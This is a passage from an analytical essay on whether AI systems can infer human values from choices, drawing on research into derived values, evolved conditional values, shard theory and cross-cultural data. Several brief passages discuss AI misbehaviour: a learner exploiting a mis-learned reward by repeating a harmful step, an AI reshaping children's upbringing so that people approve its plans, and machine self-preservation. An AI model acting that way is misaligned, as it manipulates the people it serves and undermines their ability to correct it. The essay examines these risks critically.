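De Font-Reaulx's solution is that people value many things because they expect those things to lead to others they value. He quotes David Hume's example of a man who exercises to stay healthy and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, but can give no further reason for hating pain. Avoiding pain is a basic value for this man, and exercise is a derived one.

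As a formula, the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

where r(o) is its intrinsic value and x₁ to xₙ are the other outcomes it affects. The impact of o on one of these is

The value that o derives from x is the expected value given o minus the expected value given not o: [V(x) P(x | o) + V(not x) P(not x | o)] − [V(x) P(x | not o) + V(not x) P(not x | not o)].

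The first bracket is the value the person can expect if o happens, and the second is the value they can expect if it doesn't. The probabilities are the person's own estimates.

Suppose that Miriam is deciding whether to have a flu vaccination. Having flu is worth −10 to her and not having it is worth 0. She believes that the vaccine would cut her risk from 0.4 to 0.1. If vaccination has no intrinsic value, it is worth

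(−10 × 0.1) − (−10 × 0.4) = 3.

In a town where flu is ten times rarer, the vaccine would cut her risk from 0.04 to 0.01, so it would be worth only 0.3. If she were already immune, it would be worth nothing.

Now suppose the sore arm and the trip to the clinic give vaccination an intrinsic value of −1. Its total value is then 2 in the first town and −0.7 in the second, so Miriam would have the injection in the first and refuse it in the second. Someone who watched two people with Miriam's values, one in each town, might conclude that they disagreed about health. Across a hundred towns there could be a hundred different values for vaccination. But if people everywhere shared Miriam's basic values and knew the local risks, a learner would need only two numbers about them, one for flu and one for the injection, and could get the rest from health records.

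The formula needs two precautions. First, the probabilities must describe causal effects. If most vaccinated people work in hospitals, they may catch flu more often than other people even though the vaccine protects them. De Font-Reaulx therefore recommends asking what would happen if someone intervened to make o true. Second, when one derived value depends on another, the same value must not be counted twice. Suppose flu is bad only because it costs Miriam a week's wages, worth 10 to her. The formula gives −10 for having flu and +10 for not having it. Using both numbers would value the vaccine at 6 instead of 3. Setting the value of not having flu to 0 avoids this.

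The same reasoning could explain the difference between Aster and Birch. Suppose that in both societies a unit of freedom is worth 3, a unit of cohesion is worth 0.5 for its own sake, and an invasion is worth −50. Birch has a hostile neighbour, and each unit of cohesion cuts its risk of invasion by five percentage points. A unit of cohesion is therefore worth 0.5 + 50 × 0.05 = 3 in Birch, so its people will trade one unit of freedom for one of cohesion. Aster is safer, and a unit of cohesion cuts its risk by only one point, so cohesion is worth 1 there and its people will want three units for each unit of freedom. If a unit of cohesion cuts Cedar's risk by three points, cohesion is worth 2 there and its people will want 1.5 units. The learner can then predict that Cedar will pass the national service law, which offers two units of cohesion for one of freedom, without having seen Cedar vote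 on anything.

This is a direct reply to premises 2 and 4 of the case against recovery. The rates in Aster and Birch follow from shared aims and different borders, though they look accidental to someone who sees only the votes.

### What a utility function leaves out

De Font-Reaulx thinks researchers have overlooked this structure because they usually represent values with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person prefers. Miriam's utility function could assign vaccination a 2, but it could not record that she wants the vaccine because of the flu. If a new drug made flu harmless, someone who had only the numbers would see no reason to change the 2.

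Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, make the same complaint about preference rankings, which can't show that someone looks after their health to be there for their children. A ranking could include such reasons indirectly if it covered every combination of circumstances, but they consider this impractical because there are too many combinations. They also mention that family may matter to someone as part of a good life. De Font-Reaulx's formula doesn't cover this kind of dependence, because a part of something is not a cause of it.

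De Font-Reaulx also worries that an IRL system would infer from Miriam's vaccination that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, and so could not infer that she wants to avoid flu. This criticism seems too strong for IRL in general. The standard IRL model already includes later rewards, so it could represent a school-leaver who studies only to get a better job. But the learner needs a model that has flu among its states and includes the vaccine's effect on it, and many practical systems that learn from people's comparisons have no such model.

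### Working backwards from choices to reasons

A learner can use the same links to infer basic values from derived ones. De Font-Reaulx builds on Bayesian theory of mind, a method Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum developed to explain people's actions. The learner lists combinations of beliefs and desires that someone might have, gives each a probability, and raises the probability of those that would make the person's action likely.

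In one of de Font-Reaulx's examples, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. Suppose the learner starts with a 2% probability that Ben likes anchovies, a 50% probability that he would take the can if he does, and a 5% probability that he would take it by mistake if he doesn't. Multiplying these gives 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 for liking anchovies and 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049 for a mistake, so a mistake is about five times as likely.

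De Font-Reaulx proposes extending the method from actions to values. After seeing Miriam at the clinic, the learner can infer that she wants to be vaccinated, and from this that she probably wants to avoid flu. It can then predict that she will keep away from a feverish colleague, although it has never seen her do so. Like every method of inferring values from behaviour, this one still relies on assumptions about how well people choose.

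### Exchange rates among basic values

Some values must be basic, meaning that they are not derived from others. In the example of Aster and Birch, nothing explains why freedom is worth 3 and an invasion −50. A sceptic could accept everything so far and say that the arbitrary part of human values is how much the basic ones are worth relative to each other.

That would still be a much smaller claim, because a learner can measure a few basic rates without explaining them. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, measured the rate at which people trade their own gains against a stranger's. Participants repeatedly chose between two ways of giving themselves and another player one to five points each, which allows 625 different choices. Most put some weight on the stranger's points but about nine times as much on their own. They also disliked being ahead of the other player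 more than being behind.

Some participants also predicted other people's choices. A model that started with a range of possible weights and updated it after every choice matched their predictions better than models that sorted people into types. People therefore seem to estimate each other's exchange rates roughly as a Bayesian learner would, though their starting assumptions can be wrong. For example, they expected others to mind being behind more than being ahead.

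### Means that become ends

The origin of a value is a poor guide to whether it still depends on anything else. Someone may start saving money to be secure in old age and carry on long after they have more than they could spend. A learner that knew why they started would wrongly expect them to stop. The taste for fatty food has likewise persisted after winters stopped being dangerous.

Machines can also confuse means with ends when they learn from people. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes their taste, her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes their taste but wants to be healthy, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

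Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion can be disastrous. In their example, a machine can win a large prize for someone only by taking a step that the person dislikes, and a long wait follows each prize. Say the prize is worth 100, the step is worth −1 and the wait lasts about 100 turns. Each round takes about 102 turns and yields 99, or nearly 1 per turn. If the learner mistakenly values the step at 5, repeating it for ever appears to yield 5 per turn, while continuing to win prizes appears to yield about 1. The machine therefore repeats the step, and the person loses 1 every turn, the worst possible result. Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent with a learned reward function stayed at the top of a ladder instead of getting the key.

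The confusion does less harm in other settings. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) supposes that people judge each step by how far it falls short of the best one available. The best step then always scores 0 and worse ones score less, so a machine that treats these scores as rewards gains nothing by repeating a useful step. It behaves correctly if the scores are exact, but errors in estimating them can still make going round in circles seem worthwhile.

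De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, now doubts that anything is simply an end or a means. If people learn goals such as proving a famous conjecture, he asks, what were they trying to achieve while they learned? He suggests that the mind estimates a single quantity, which he calls basic value. Innate reward signals, such as those that food or injury triggers, are evidence about this quantity, and reasoning can also revise the estimate. For example, someone who wants a doughnut wants it less after reading that it has 600 calories. On this view, even a person's deepest commitments are estimates that new evidence could change, and learning a person's values would require knowing what evidence the person has had.

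### False beliefs

A derived value depends on what the person believes, so a learner that knows only the facts can misjudge it. If Miriam thought the vaccine would raise her risk of flu from 0.4 to 0.5, its effect would be worth −1 to her, however well it really worked.

Her choice alone may not show whether her beliefs or her values are unusual. Suppose she refuses a vaccine that would cut her risk of flu by 30 percentage points. She may know this but hardly mind flu, valuing it at −1. Or she may still value it at −10 but think the vaccine cuts her risk by only three points. In both cases the reduction in risk is worth 0.3 to her, too little to outweigh the drawbacks of the injection, but accurate information would change her mind only in the second. To tell which case it is, the learner could ask what she believes, or see whether she pays for some other protection she knows is effective.

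*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows how a learner could separate a person's goals from their beliefs in a simple setting. The person wants a robot on a grid to reach treasure quickly, and wrongly believes that if it leaves the grid on the left, it will reappear on the right, near the treasure. A learner that assumed this belief was correct could conclude that the person liked the left side for its own sake. Marklund and Van Roy's learner separately estimates what the person values along a route and what they expect to happen afterwards. When two routes end in the same place, the person expects the same things to happen afterwards, so their choice depends only on the routes themselves. In simulations, the learner recovered the person's goal even when their beliefs were false. People's beliefs also change with experience, and *Learning the Preferences of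 a Learning Agent* proves that certain guarantees about inferring what an agent wants are impossible for some kinds of agents that improve over time.

False beliefs also make it harder to decide what it means to serve someone. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help a person smoke if they only want to because they think smoking is harmless. He leaves the question open. Telling the person first that smoking is harmful would at least show whether they still wanted to smoke.

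### How much of a value bundle is derived

De Font-Reaulx presented the paper at a NeurIPS workshop, but there seems to be no published reply to it and no direct test of his formula. The nearest evidence comes from *Estimating attitudes toward vaccination* (2023), in which Madsen, Cordier and colleagues asked people how necessary a vaccine would be in 32 imaginary situations. The situations combined different levels of infection risk, severity, vaccine safety, government advice and social pressure. The researchers then asked 514 other people in the United States what they believed about these five things for either COVID-19 or flu. The first group's average answers, combined with the beliefs of each person in the second group, accounted for 53% of the variation in how necessary the second group thought the COVID-19 vaccine was, and 44% for the flu vaccine.

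Since the researchers fitted nothing to the second group's answers, this is good evidence that people with different attitudes to vaccines can share much of the same reasoning. Participants who had refused the COVID-19 vaccine rated its safety at 0.49 on average, while those who had accepted it rated it at 0.87. But the questions were about an imaginary 40-year-old, and some people may have called the vaccine unsafe because they already disliked it. The unexplained half could come from different basic values, missing beliefs or careless answers.

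Weisman and Gibson (2025), in *Modeling a network of beliefs surrounding parents’ endorsement of COVID vaccines*, surveyed 1,524 American parents on 13 sets of attitudes. Their model predicted each set from the other twelve and accounted for 70% of the variation among parents whose answers were not used to fit it. Beliefs about how severe COVID-19 is for children mattered surprisingly little, although by the formula a vaccine against a harmless disease should be worth nothing. The parents may have cared more about protecting other people, since beliefs about benefits to the community mattered a great deal. The data did not determine the direction of six of the model's 32 links, so the model's accuracy doesn't establish that the parents derived their attitudes from their beliefs.

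Knowing people's circumstances can partly substitute for knowing their beliefs. *Belief correlations with parental vaccine hesitancy* found in a national survey of parents that beliefs predicted reluctance to vaccinate better than demographics did, though demographics helped to predict the beliefs. Probability estimates may not be the best beliefs to measure. Liao, Wong and Fielding (2013), in *Comparison of Different Risk Perception Measures in Predicting Seasonal Influenza Vaccination*, followed 505 students and staff at a Hong Kong university and found that feeling at risk predicted later vaccination better than people's estimates of their risk did.

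Researchers could test this directly by asking people how bad flu is, how unpleasant the injection is, and how likely they think they are to catch flu with and without the vaccine. They could use the formula to predict what each person would pay for the vaccine, then give half of them new information about the risk and see whether their offers changed by the predicted amount. Repeating the test for jobs, laws and friendships would give a rough idea of how much of a value bundle is derived.

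Removing the effect altogether would reveal more. If Birch's neighbour disarmed for good, and Birch's people valued cohesion only in the way the example supposes, they would start to demand six units of cohesion for each unit of freedom they gave up. If they understood that the danger was over and still traded one for one, they would value cohesion for some other reason, perhaps because growing up under threat had changed what they cared about for its own sake.

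## Values that depend on upbringing and society

Growing up under threat may lead people anywhere, including Birch, to value cohesion for its own sake. The same rule would then produce the different weights in Aster and Birch, and a learner that had inferred the rule could apply it to Cedar. This is the most direct reply to the worry about arbitrary values. Someone who gives it can accept that the weights are contingent and unjustified, and need only claim that they vary systematically.

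### Values as shared machinery

The example of childhood danger comes from a December 2025 proposal for telling AI systems what "human values" means. The proposal draws on evolutionary psychology, which explains features of the mind by how they helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce. It defines human values as the evolved machinery that nearly everyone shares and that underlies each person's moral intuitions, together with simpler tastes such as liking flowers and mild weather. If the effect of childhood danger turned out to be both real and an adaptation, the definition would include the whole rule, not any one society's weights.

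This kind of machinery gives only a partial ordering of outcomes. Almost everyone has the intuition that killing all humans would be terrible and that fairness is good, but people's intuitions are unclear on many other questions and give no guidance on the geography of Jupiter's moons. Suppose that a society requires between one and three units of cohesion to give up a unit of freedom, depending on its people's upbringing. Every society would then reject a law that gained half a unit of cohesion for each unit of freedom lost, and accept one that gained four. If national service gained two, what people share would not settle whether it is better than no law. A learner could settle it for a particular society, but only by finding out how its people grew up.

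The definition may be too strict for a learner's purposes. If danger in childhood changed people's weights only as a side effect of stress, the change would not be an adaptation, and the definition would exclude it. The learner would still need to account for the change to predict Cedar's votes.

### Responses that switch with conditions

Many species of grasshopper can be green or dark. Nettle (2009), in *Beyond nature versus culture*, explains that a grasshopper develops a green body on grass and a dark one on burnt ground, which makes it harder for predators to see. The offspring of dark parents turn green if moved to a grassy field. Green and dark populations look different because of the ground they live on, but both inherit the ability to match it.

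In biology, a reaction norm is the range of forms that one set of genes can produce in different environments. *The evolution of personality disorders*, a review of evolutionary explanations, applies the idea to personality and contrasts flexible traits with canalized ones, which develop the same way in any environment. A conditional value would be a reaction norm in which the weight a person gives to cohesion varies with the level of danger.

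Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, introduced the term "evoked culture" for differences between groups that arise because similar minds respond to different surroundings. They compared the mind to a jukebox that holds the same records everywhere but plays a different one depending on where it stands. Transmitted culture, such as a carpet pattern or a language, passes from person to person. *Evoked and transmitted culture models* places the two at opposite ends of a continuum, with family size towards the evoked end. As countries such as Iran and Korea grew richer, women went from having about six children to about two, whatever the country's religious tradition. This is good evidence that conditions affect choices in a regular way, but weaker evidence that they affect basic values, since parents who want the same things as before might have fewer children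 when each one costs more to raise.

Nettle's main example is attraction. People in places where food often runs short tend to prefer larger bodies, while people in rich countries prefer thinner ones. In a 2005 experiment by Nelson and Morrison, male students preferred heavier bodies when they were hungry than after a meal. The experiment shows that a preference can change with conditions without anyone teaching it, but a short-term change like this is very different from a lifelong preference formed in childhood.

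Some responses may also switch abruptly. Nettle describes an explanation by Holden, Sear and Mace of why some societies pass wealth to sons and others to daughters. A daughter's children are certainly her parents' grandchildren, but a son's wife may have had a child by another man. If this is true of one child in ten, giving a herd of cattle to the son benefits the parents' own grandchildren more only if it helps his wife's children more than 1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11 times as much as it would help the daughter's. Near that threshold, a small change in the herd's value to a son can reverse which child the parents should favour.

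It is less clear that evolution could have produced a lasting response to danger in childhood. Such a response helps only if childhood is a good guide to adult life. Suppose that half of all childhoods are dangerous and that adult life matches childhood 60% of the time. Someone who prepares for the conditions they grew up in will be right 60% of the time, and someone who always prepares for danger will be right half the time. The drawbacks of being flexible could easily cancel this small advantage. *Can impulsivity evolve in response to childhood environmental harshness?* critically examines whether evolution could have produced a similar proposed response, in which hardship early in life makes adults impulsive.

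### Learning from rewards

Childhood could have a lasting effect on people's values without any specially evolved switch, if people learn their values from experience and similar rewards drive that learning in everyone. Two alignment researchers proposed such an account, called shard theory, in 2022. They assume that most of the cortex starts out with roughly random local wiring. Genes could then hardly encode a fear of death, because nothing fixes in advance which brain cells will come to represent death. But genes can build a simple circuit that gives a reward when a hungry child tastes sugar.

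Suppose a baby happens to sip some juice. The reward strengthens whatever led to the sip, such as reaching for a pouch in front of them. Once the baby can keep track of things out of sight, they also learn to turn round for a pouch behind them. These habits build up into what the theory calls a shard, a set of influences on decisions that is strongest in situations like those where it formed. By then the baby wants juice, which is different from wanting the reward signal. Similarly, a child in Birch who often felt relief when the neighbours gathered in a shelter might come to value their company more than a child in Aster would.

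On this account, how much a value weighs in a decision depends on the present situation as well as the person's past. Many people who would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them would not give the price of the shoes to save a child far away. Shard theorists explain this by supposing that people mostly learned to care about children face to face, so a child they can see affects their decisions more.

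### Learning from other people

People also learn what to value by watching others. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) assumes that some rewards and punishments are innate and the same in every culture, including food, pain, and certain social and intellectual satisfactions. In its account, people acquire all their other ends by imitating others or by coming to value things that repeatedly precede an innate reward.

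An experiment with rats shows how the first process turns something neutral into an end. The rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The researchers then paired the sugar water with a chemical that made the rats ill, so that they no longer wanted it. The rats still pressed a lever repeatedly just to see the cue, so they almost certainly did not want the cue as a means to the sugar water. In an experiment on imitation, plastic discs improved the performance of children aged three to five only after the children had watched other children receive discs.

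Rigoli and Lennon think that the structure of a society determines which of these experiences people have. Their example is a medieval French serf who risks punishment from the local lord for disobedience and so comes to value obedience for its own sake. When the structure changes, new experiences start to produce new values, but people keep imitating neighbours who hold the old values. Whom they imitate also depends on the culture. Serfs probably copied other serfs because nobles seemed too unlike them, while people today may be more willing to copy the rich.

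The historical examples are only suggestive. After the Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, landlords needed the surviving peasants more, and revolts were frequent. Rigoli and Lennon follow historians who think that peasants had come to want freedom and autonomy. But the peasants may have wanted freedom all along and rebelled when they had a better chance of winning it, and their behaviour would have looked much the same.

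### What is innate

Nettle and Scott-Phillips (2023), in *Is a non-evolutionary psychology possible?*, expect the same combination of experiences to affect all humans in similar ways, because their minds are similar. For example, people everywhere tend not to be attracted to those they grew up with, although who grows up together varies a great deal.

Researchers disagree about how much evolution built in. Tooby and Cosmides think people inherit many specialised mechanisms for tasks such as choosing a mate or detecting cheats, each responding to particular cues. Nettle and Scott-Phillips contrast this with the view of the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who thinks people inherit a small starter kit that includes social motives, attention to faces and a general ability to learn associations, and that culture builds much of the rest. Shard theorists also favour explanations based on simple rewards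 and general learning. Rigoli and Lennon add imitation, which lets someone acquire a value without experiencing a reward for it.

Shard theory has faced two objections on this point. The first is that political attitudes are partly heritable, so genes must affect them somehow. A defender of the theory replied that mathematical skill is probably heritable too, though evolution is unlikely to have built a mechanism for mathematics, and that genes may simply affect how well particular brain regions learn. The second is that a dog raised exactly like a child would end up with very different values. That is true, but the dog may have different innate rewards, which the theory allows.

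The answer affects what a learner needs to know. If danger works like burnt ground, a few facts about Birch may be enough to predict its weights. If people build up their values from thousands of rewards, the learner may need detailed life histories, and two children on the same street could end up with different values.

### The rule as a formula

All these accounts fit the same general formula:

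weights = f(conditions; shared parameters) + remainder

The conditions are facts about people's upbringing and surroundings, such as how dangerous their childhoods were. The shared parameters are numbers that are the same for everyone, such as how much each degree of danger adds to the weight on cohesion. The function f uses both to predict a society's weights, and the remainder is the part of those weights that it does not predict.

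Suppose a learner wants to know ten weights for each of 200 societies. Without a rule, it has to find

200 × 10 = 2,000

separate numbers. Now suppose that each weight depends in a straight line on nine conditions. The rule for one weight then needs nine slopes and a starting level, so the rule for all ten needs

10 × (9 + 1) = 100

numbers, a twentieth as many. Adding another thousand societies would not increase this total, whereas a separate list would need 10,000 more entries.

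The learner must also know the conditions, which are 200 × 9 = 1,800 facts. That is nearly as many numbers as the rule replaces, but these are much easier to get, because historians and statisticians record wars, harvests and incomes, while nobody records exchange rates. The rule is useful to the extent that the remainders are too small to change many decisions. A learner that needed every weight exactly would have to add 2,000 remainders to the 100 parameters, and would save nothing.

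### Predicting a society nobody has observed

Suppose the learner rates the danger that each society's adults faced as children from 0 to 10. Aster scores 1 and requires three units of cohesion for a unit of freedom, while Birch scores 9 and requires one. The straight line through these two points is

rate = 3.25 − 0.25 × danger.

Cedar scores 6, so the learner predicts a rate of 1.75. National service offers two units, so Cedar should pass it.

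The learner's confidence should depend on the remainder. The learner can't estimate this from two societies, because a straight line fits any two points perfectly. With data from fifty societies, the learner could see how far they typically fall from the line. The table assumes that the remainders follow a bell curve and that the learner has enough data to know the line accurately.

| Typical size of the remainder | Range that should contain Cedar's rate about two times in three | Chance that Cedar passes the law |
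|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.65 to 1.85 | 99% |
| 0.25 | 1.5 to 2 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 to 2.25 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.75 to 2.75 | 60% |

In the last row, the rule is hardly better than a coin toss for this law. It would still be useful for a law that offered four units, which Cedar would pass about 99% of the time.

Once Cedar starts voting, the learner can combine the rule with Cedar's votes. Suppose the typical remainder is 0.5, and Cedar's first few votes suggest a rate of 2.25 with a typical error of 0.25. That error is half the typical remainder, so the votes should count four times as much as the rule, and the best estimate is (1.75 + 4 × 2.25) / 5 = 2.15. The learner should now expect Cedar to reject national service. The learner can still learn Cedar's values when the remainder is large, but it has to get more of its evidence from Cedar.

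The learner also has to separate the effects of past danger from those of present danger. Suppose Birch's neighbour disarmed forty years ago. If the extra weight on cohesion was derived from the threat, it should have disappeared at about the same time in people of every age. If it came from growing up under the threat, people over fifty should still give cohesion more weight than people under forty do. Age itself might make people value cohesion more, so the learner should check whether the gap between old and young is larger in Birch than in Aster, where nothing changed.

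### Conflict within a society

Critics of the December 2025 proposal pointed out that people's values conflict within societies as well as between them. Its author had suggested that 2–4% of people might have genes for different values. One critic thought politics suggests a split closer to 50–50 on questions where people can't each have their own way. The author replied that the definition covers what the great majority share and leaves open the questions where people differ.

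A better answer is that people who share a rule can still split evenly. If half of Birch's voters grew up before the neighbour disarmed and half afterwards, the older half might require one unit of cohesion to give up a unit of freedom, while the younger half might require three. They would then split evenly over national service. Nobody in Birch would have the average rate of two, so the learner should apply the rule to each generation separately. Elections also exaggerate disagreement, because parties that want to win tend to adjust their policies until each has a chance of getting half the votes, and no party proposes policies that nearly everyone opposes, such as poisoning the wells.

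The same critic noted that people with a common genetic inheritance still have different blood types, and may have different moral types too. If so, some of the parameters vary between people, so the learner would have to estimate them from each person's own choices, and the rule would explain less. Knowing why two generations disagree also doesn't settle whose views should count.

### Tribalism and the desire for power

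An evolutionary account of human values will include some that many people would rather not have. One critic argued that concern for all of humanity developed late, while tribal loyalty, ambition and the urge to dominate are ancient. An AI that copied human values would therefore not be safe.

The proposal's author agreed that an AI should not copy human motives. Self-preservation, for example, is reasonable in a person but dangerous in a machine that people may need to switch off. The AI is meant to study human values in order to serve the people who hold them. On tribalism, the author argued that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear-armed alliances, the sensible tribe to belong to is the whole species. The critic replied that technologically advanced tribalists are destroying each other now.

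The critic seems to be right. Calling the whole species the sensible tribe is advice about what people would do well to value, and many of them do not value it. But a learner needs an accurate account of tribal feeling whether or not anyone approves of it. If hostility to outsiders rises with danger, as the weight people place on cohesion may, a learner that has learned this pattern can also predict when that hostility will grow and what might reduce it.

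### Different histories under the same conditions

Two societities can live under the same conditions and still have different values. Nettle and Heintz, in *Studying culture from an evolutionary psychological perspective*, note that Tooby and Cosmides themselves called their jukebox analogy unrealistically extreme, and they explain what it leaves out. Experience changes the mind's mechanisms as well as triggering them. Learning to read, for instance, reuses brain circuits that evolved for recognising objects. People also influence one another, so what someone believes depends partly on whom they happened to meet. And each new institution changes the conditions for everyone who comes later. As a result, two communities that differ in some trivial way today may have very different traditions within a few decades.

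Some of this history is predictable. Suppose that Birch's rate was 1 when the neighbour disarmed, and that the new conditions would eventually bring it to 3. If each generation takes 70% of its rate from its parents and 30% from its own experience, the rate will be 1.6 after one generation, 2.02 after two and 2.31 after three. A learner that used only present conditions would leave a large remainder unexplained, but it could predict most of that remainder if it also knew when the danger ended.

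If Nettle is right, such delays will probably also be longest where finding out for oneself is risky or difficult, because that is where people rely on tradition most. Taboos on meat are common and can last for centuries, because bad meat can cause a serious infection, while lasting taboos on fruit are rare, because trying bad fruit usually does little harm. Nobody can safely or easily test how much freedom a society should give up for cohesion, so the rate at which it trades one for the other may change slowly.

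Researchers can also treat history as a condition. *Heterogeneity of long-history migration predicts smiling, laughter and positive emotion*, for example, uses the variety of places that a population's ancestors came from. But a rule can include only a limited amount of history. With 199 independent facts about each of 200 societies, a straight-line rule could fit any weights perfectly, even random ones, and would be useless for predicting the next society. A new historical condition therefore has to improve predictions for societies that the learner did not use to fit the rule. If two societies diverged because of a chance meeting that left no record, no rule can predict the difference, so the learner has to observe both.

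### Conditions that nobody has lived under

A rule that fits past societies may fail in new conditions. Suppose Cedar's neighbour acquires a weapon that raises the danger in Cedar to 15 on the same scale. The formula gives a rate of 3.25 − 0.25 × 15 = −0.5, which would mean that people were willing to give up cohesion to have less freedom. The straight line summarised societies with danger levels between 1 and 9 reasonably well, but it has no meaning at 15.

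If the responses evolved, there is a deeper reason for caution. Nettle points out that evoked responses can evolve only when the same conditions have recurred and the same response has usually been best. No grasshopper has ancestors that survived by matching blue plastic, so evolution gives us no reason to expect a grasshopper to turn blue to match it. Growing up with an AI companion is likewise unlike anything in humanity's past, so knowing how danger affected earlier generations may not help us predict the effects of such a companion.

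A learner that had learned the process behind the rule could do better than one that had only fitted a line. If people acquire values in the way that shard theorists or Rigoli and Lennon describe, the learner could use what a child with an AI companion finds rewarding, and whom that child imitates, to predict the child's values. It could then test this prediction on the first children to grow up this way, though by then some of the effects might be hard to reverse.

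New conditions can also make an old value harmful to the people who hold it, as has happened with the taste for sugar and fat. The December 2025 proposal acknowledges that evolutionary psychology does not determine whether an AI should satisfy this taste or protect the health it damages. It suggests that the AI should discuss with people what they would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer.

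### Which conditions to assume

A learner with a perfect rule could predict what people would value after any upbringing, but it could not use that rule to determine which upbringing it ought to assume when acting for them. This matters most for an AI that can change the conditions that shape people's values.

Suppose an AI is considering a plan that would reduce Aster's freedom by three units and increase its cohesion by six. The plan scores 3 × (−3) + 1 × 6 = −3 by Aster's present weights, so its people would refuse. If the AI first arranged for the next generation to grow up in fear, that generation would give freedom a weight of only one. The plan would then score 1 × (−3) + 1 × 6 = +3, and they would sincerely approve of it. Armstrong's worry about an AI that changes people's wants to make them easier to satisfy is more serious if the AI knows the rule, because it would know which conditions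 to change.

Designers could tell the AI to use only the weights that people have now. The AI would then gain nothing by frightening children, but it would also have to keep serving values that came from war or poverty after both had ended. Designers could instead tell it to use the weights people would have after a safe and decent childhood, but someone has to decide what a decent childhood includes. Birch's parents might want their children to learn that neighbours depend on one another, while Aster's might want theirs to rely on themselves, and each group would be judging by weights that came from its own upbringing.

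An AI would have to make this choice for national service, but not for laws that people would accept whatever their upbringing. Parents and governments already make such choices when they decide how to bring up children, but they cannot predict the results as well as an AI that had learned the rule could.

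## How much conditions explain differences between societies

The rule that predicted Cedar's vote came from two imaginary societies. In real countries, the link between conditions and values is much weaker. *The Ecology-Culture Dataset* (Wormley, Kwon and colleagues, 2022) has figures for 220 countries on nine conditions: rainfall, temperature, income per person, income inequality, unemployment, population density, life expectancy, deaths from accidents and violence, and the share of deaths due to infectious disease. It also contains 72 measures of culture, including values, personality traits, the strictness of social norms and corruption.

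*How much cultural variation around the globe is explained by ecology?* (2023), by the same group, examines how well the nine conditions account for 66 of these measures. It reports that current conditions account for 16% of the differences between countries on average, and conditions averaged over many years for 20%. Both figures allow for the tendency of neighbouring and historically related countries to be alike. Long-run averages should account for more of the differences if people's values depend partly on the conditions they grew up in, but they are also steadier measurements than a single year's rainfall or unemployment, and that alone could explain the gap.

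In The Conversation, the researchers write that conditions explain nearly 20% of the variation between societies, while studies in social psychology typically explain no more than 4 or 5% of the variation in what they examine. By that standard, 20% is a lot, but it may still be too little to predict how a particular society will vote.

### What 20% is worth to a learner

Researchers usually measure variation by taking each country's distance from the average, squaring it, and averaging the squares. A rule that accounts for 20% of the variation therefore removes 20% of the squared error. Its typical error is √0.8, or 89%, of the error a learner would make by guessing the world average for every country.

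For Cedar, the rule was that the exchange rate equals 3.25 − 0.25 × danger. Suppose that societies' danger scores typically differ from the average by two points, so the rule's predictions typically differ by half a unit of cohesion. If the rule accounts for only 20% of the variation, the remainder (the part of a society's rate that the rule misses) must typically be a whole unit, because

0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 20%.

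The best guess for Cedar is still 1.75, but the learner can be only 60% confident that Cedar will pass the national service law. If the average society has a rate of 2, a learner that knew nothing about Cedar would put the chance at 50%. The learner could be 84% confident only if the rule accounted for 80% of the variation.

The 20% figure is also an average over very different measures, so it is only a rough guide to values. Wormley and colleagues looked at values separately in a small exploratory analysis of 43 countries. They grouped the countries by seven cultural values from the psychologist Schwartz, and then by their conditions. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the two groupings match, the result was 0.26 for current conditions, 0.30 for how much conditions had varied over the years, and −0.04 for one measure of how unpredictable they had been. South Korea and Spain, for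 example, had very similar conditions but were in different groups for values.

Culture may also shape some of the nine conditions. People who trust strangers may trade more and grow richer, and people who prize family honour may fight more duels. A learner can use the link between conditions and values to predict Cedar's present values, whichever causes the other. To predict what would happen to those values if Cedar grew richer, it must also learn whether wealth changes them.

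### Farmers assigned to rice or wheat

The Chinese government once came close to randomly assigning people to farm rice or wheat, though nobody can randomly assign countries to be rich or poor. In the 1950s it founded two state farms 56 kilometres apart in the northern region of Ningxia. They had almost the same weather and similar amounts of land, but one lay low enough beside the Yellow River to grow paddy rice, while most of the other was too high to irrigate cheaply and grew wheat. Officials sent former soldiers, young people from the cities and ordinary citizens to both farms, apparently without considering who would suit which crop.

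Rice and wheat require different amounts of cooperation. According to *Relationship between rice farming and polygenic scores*, paddy rice traditionally took about twice as many hours of work as wheat, and farmers who shared an irrigation system sometimes had to flood and drain their fields at the same time. The rice theory of culture holds that depending on one another in this way makes people more collectivistic, meaning that close ties and the duties that come with them matter more to them.

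*People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic* (Talhelm and Dong, 2024) tested 234 people from the two farms, about three quarters of whom had grown up there. One of the tests comes close to measuring an exchange rate. Participants imagined a business deal with a friend or a stranger, who was either honest or dishonest, and could then pay to add money to that person's account or remove money from it. The rice farmers favoured the friend over the stranger by $24 more than the wheat farmers did, largely because they punished the dishonest stranger more harshly. In an earlier study, the gap between students in Singapore and the United States was $50.

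In another test, participants drew circles for themselves and their family members. The wheat farmers drew themselves larger compared with their family than the rice farmers did, and the difference between the farms was about two thirds of the difference between Britain and Japan. When they drew friends instead, the two farms did not clearly differ. The rice farmers were also more likely than the wheat farmers to pair a rabbit with a carrot, which it eats, rather than with a cat, another mammal. That gap was 28% of the gap between northern and southern China.

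These differences look large compared with the gaps between countries, but they are small compared with the differences among farmers on the same farm. The crop's correlations with the three clear results ranged from 0.15 to 0.18, which, when squared, means that the crop accounted for only 2 to 3% of the variation among individuals. A learner that knew which farm someone came from could infer a little about the farm's average but almost nothing about that person.

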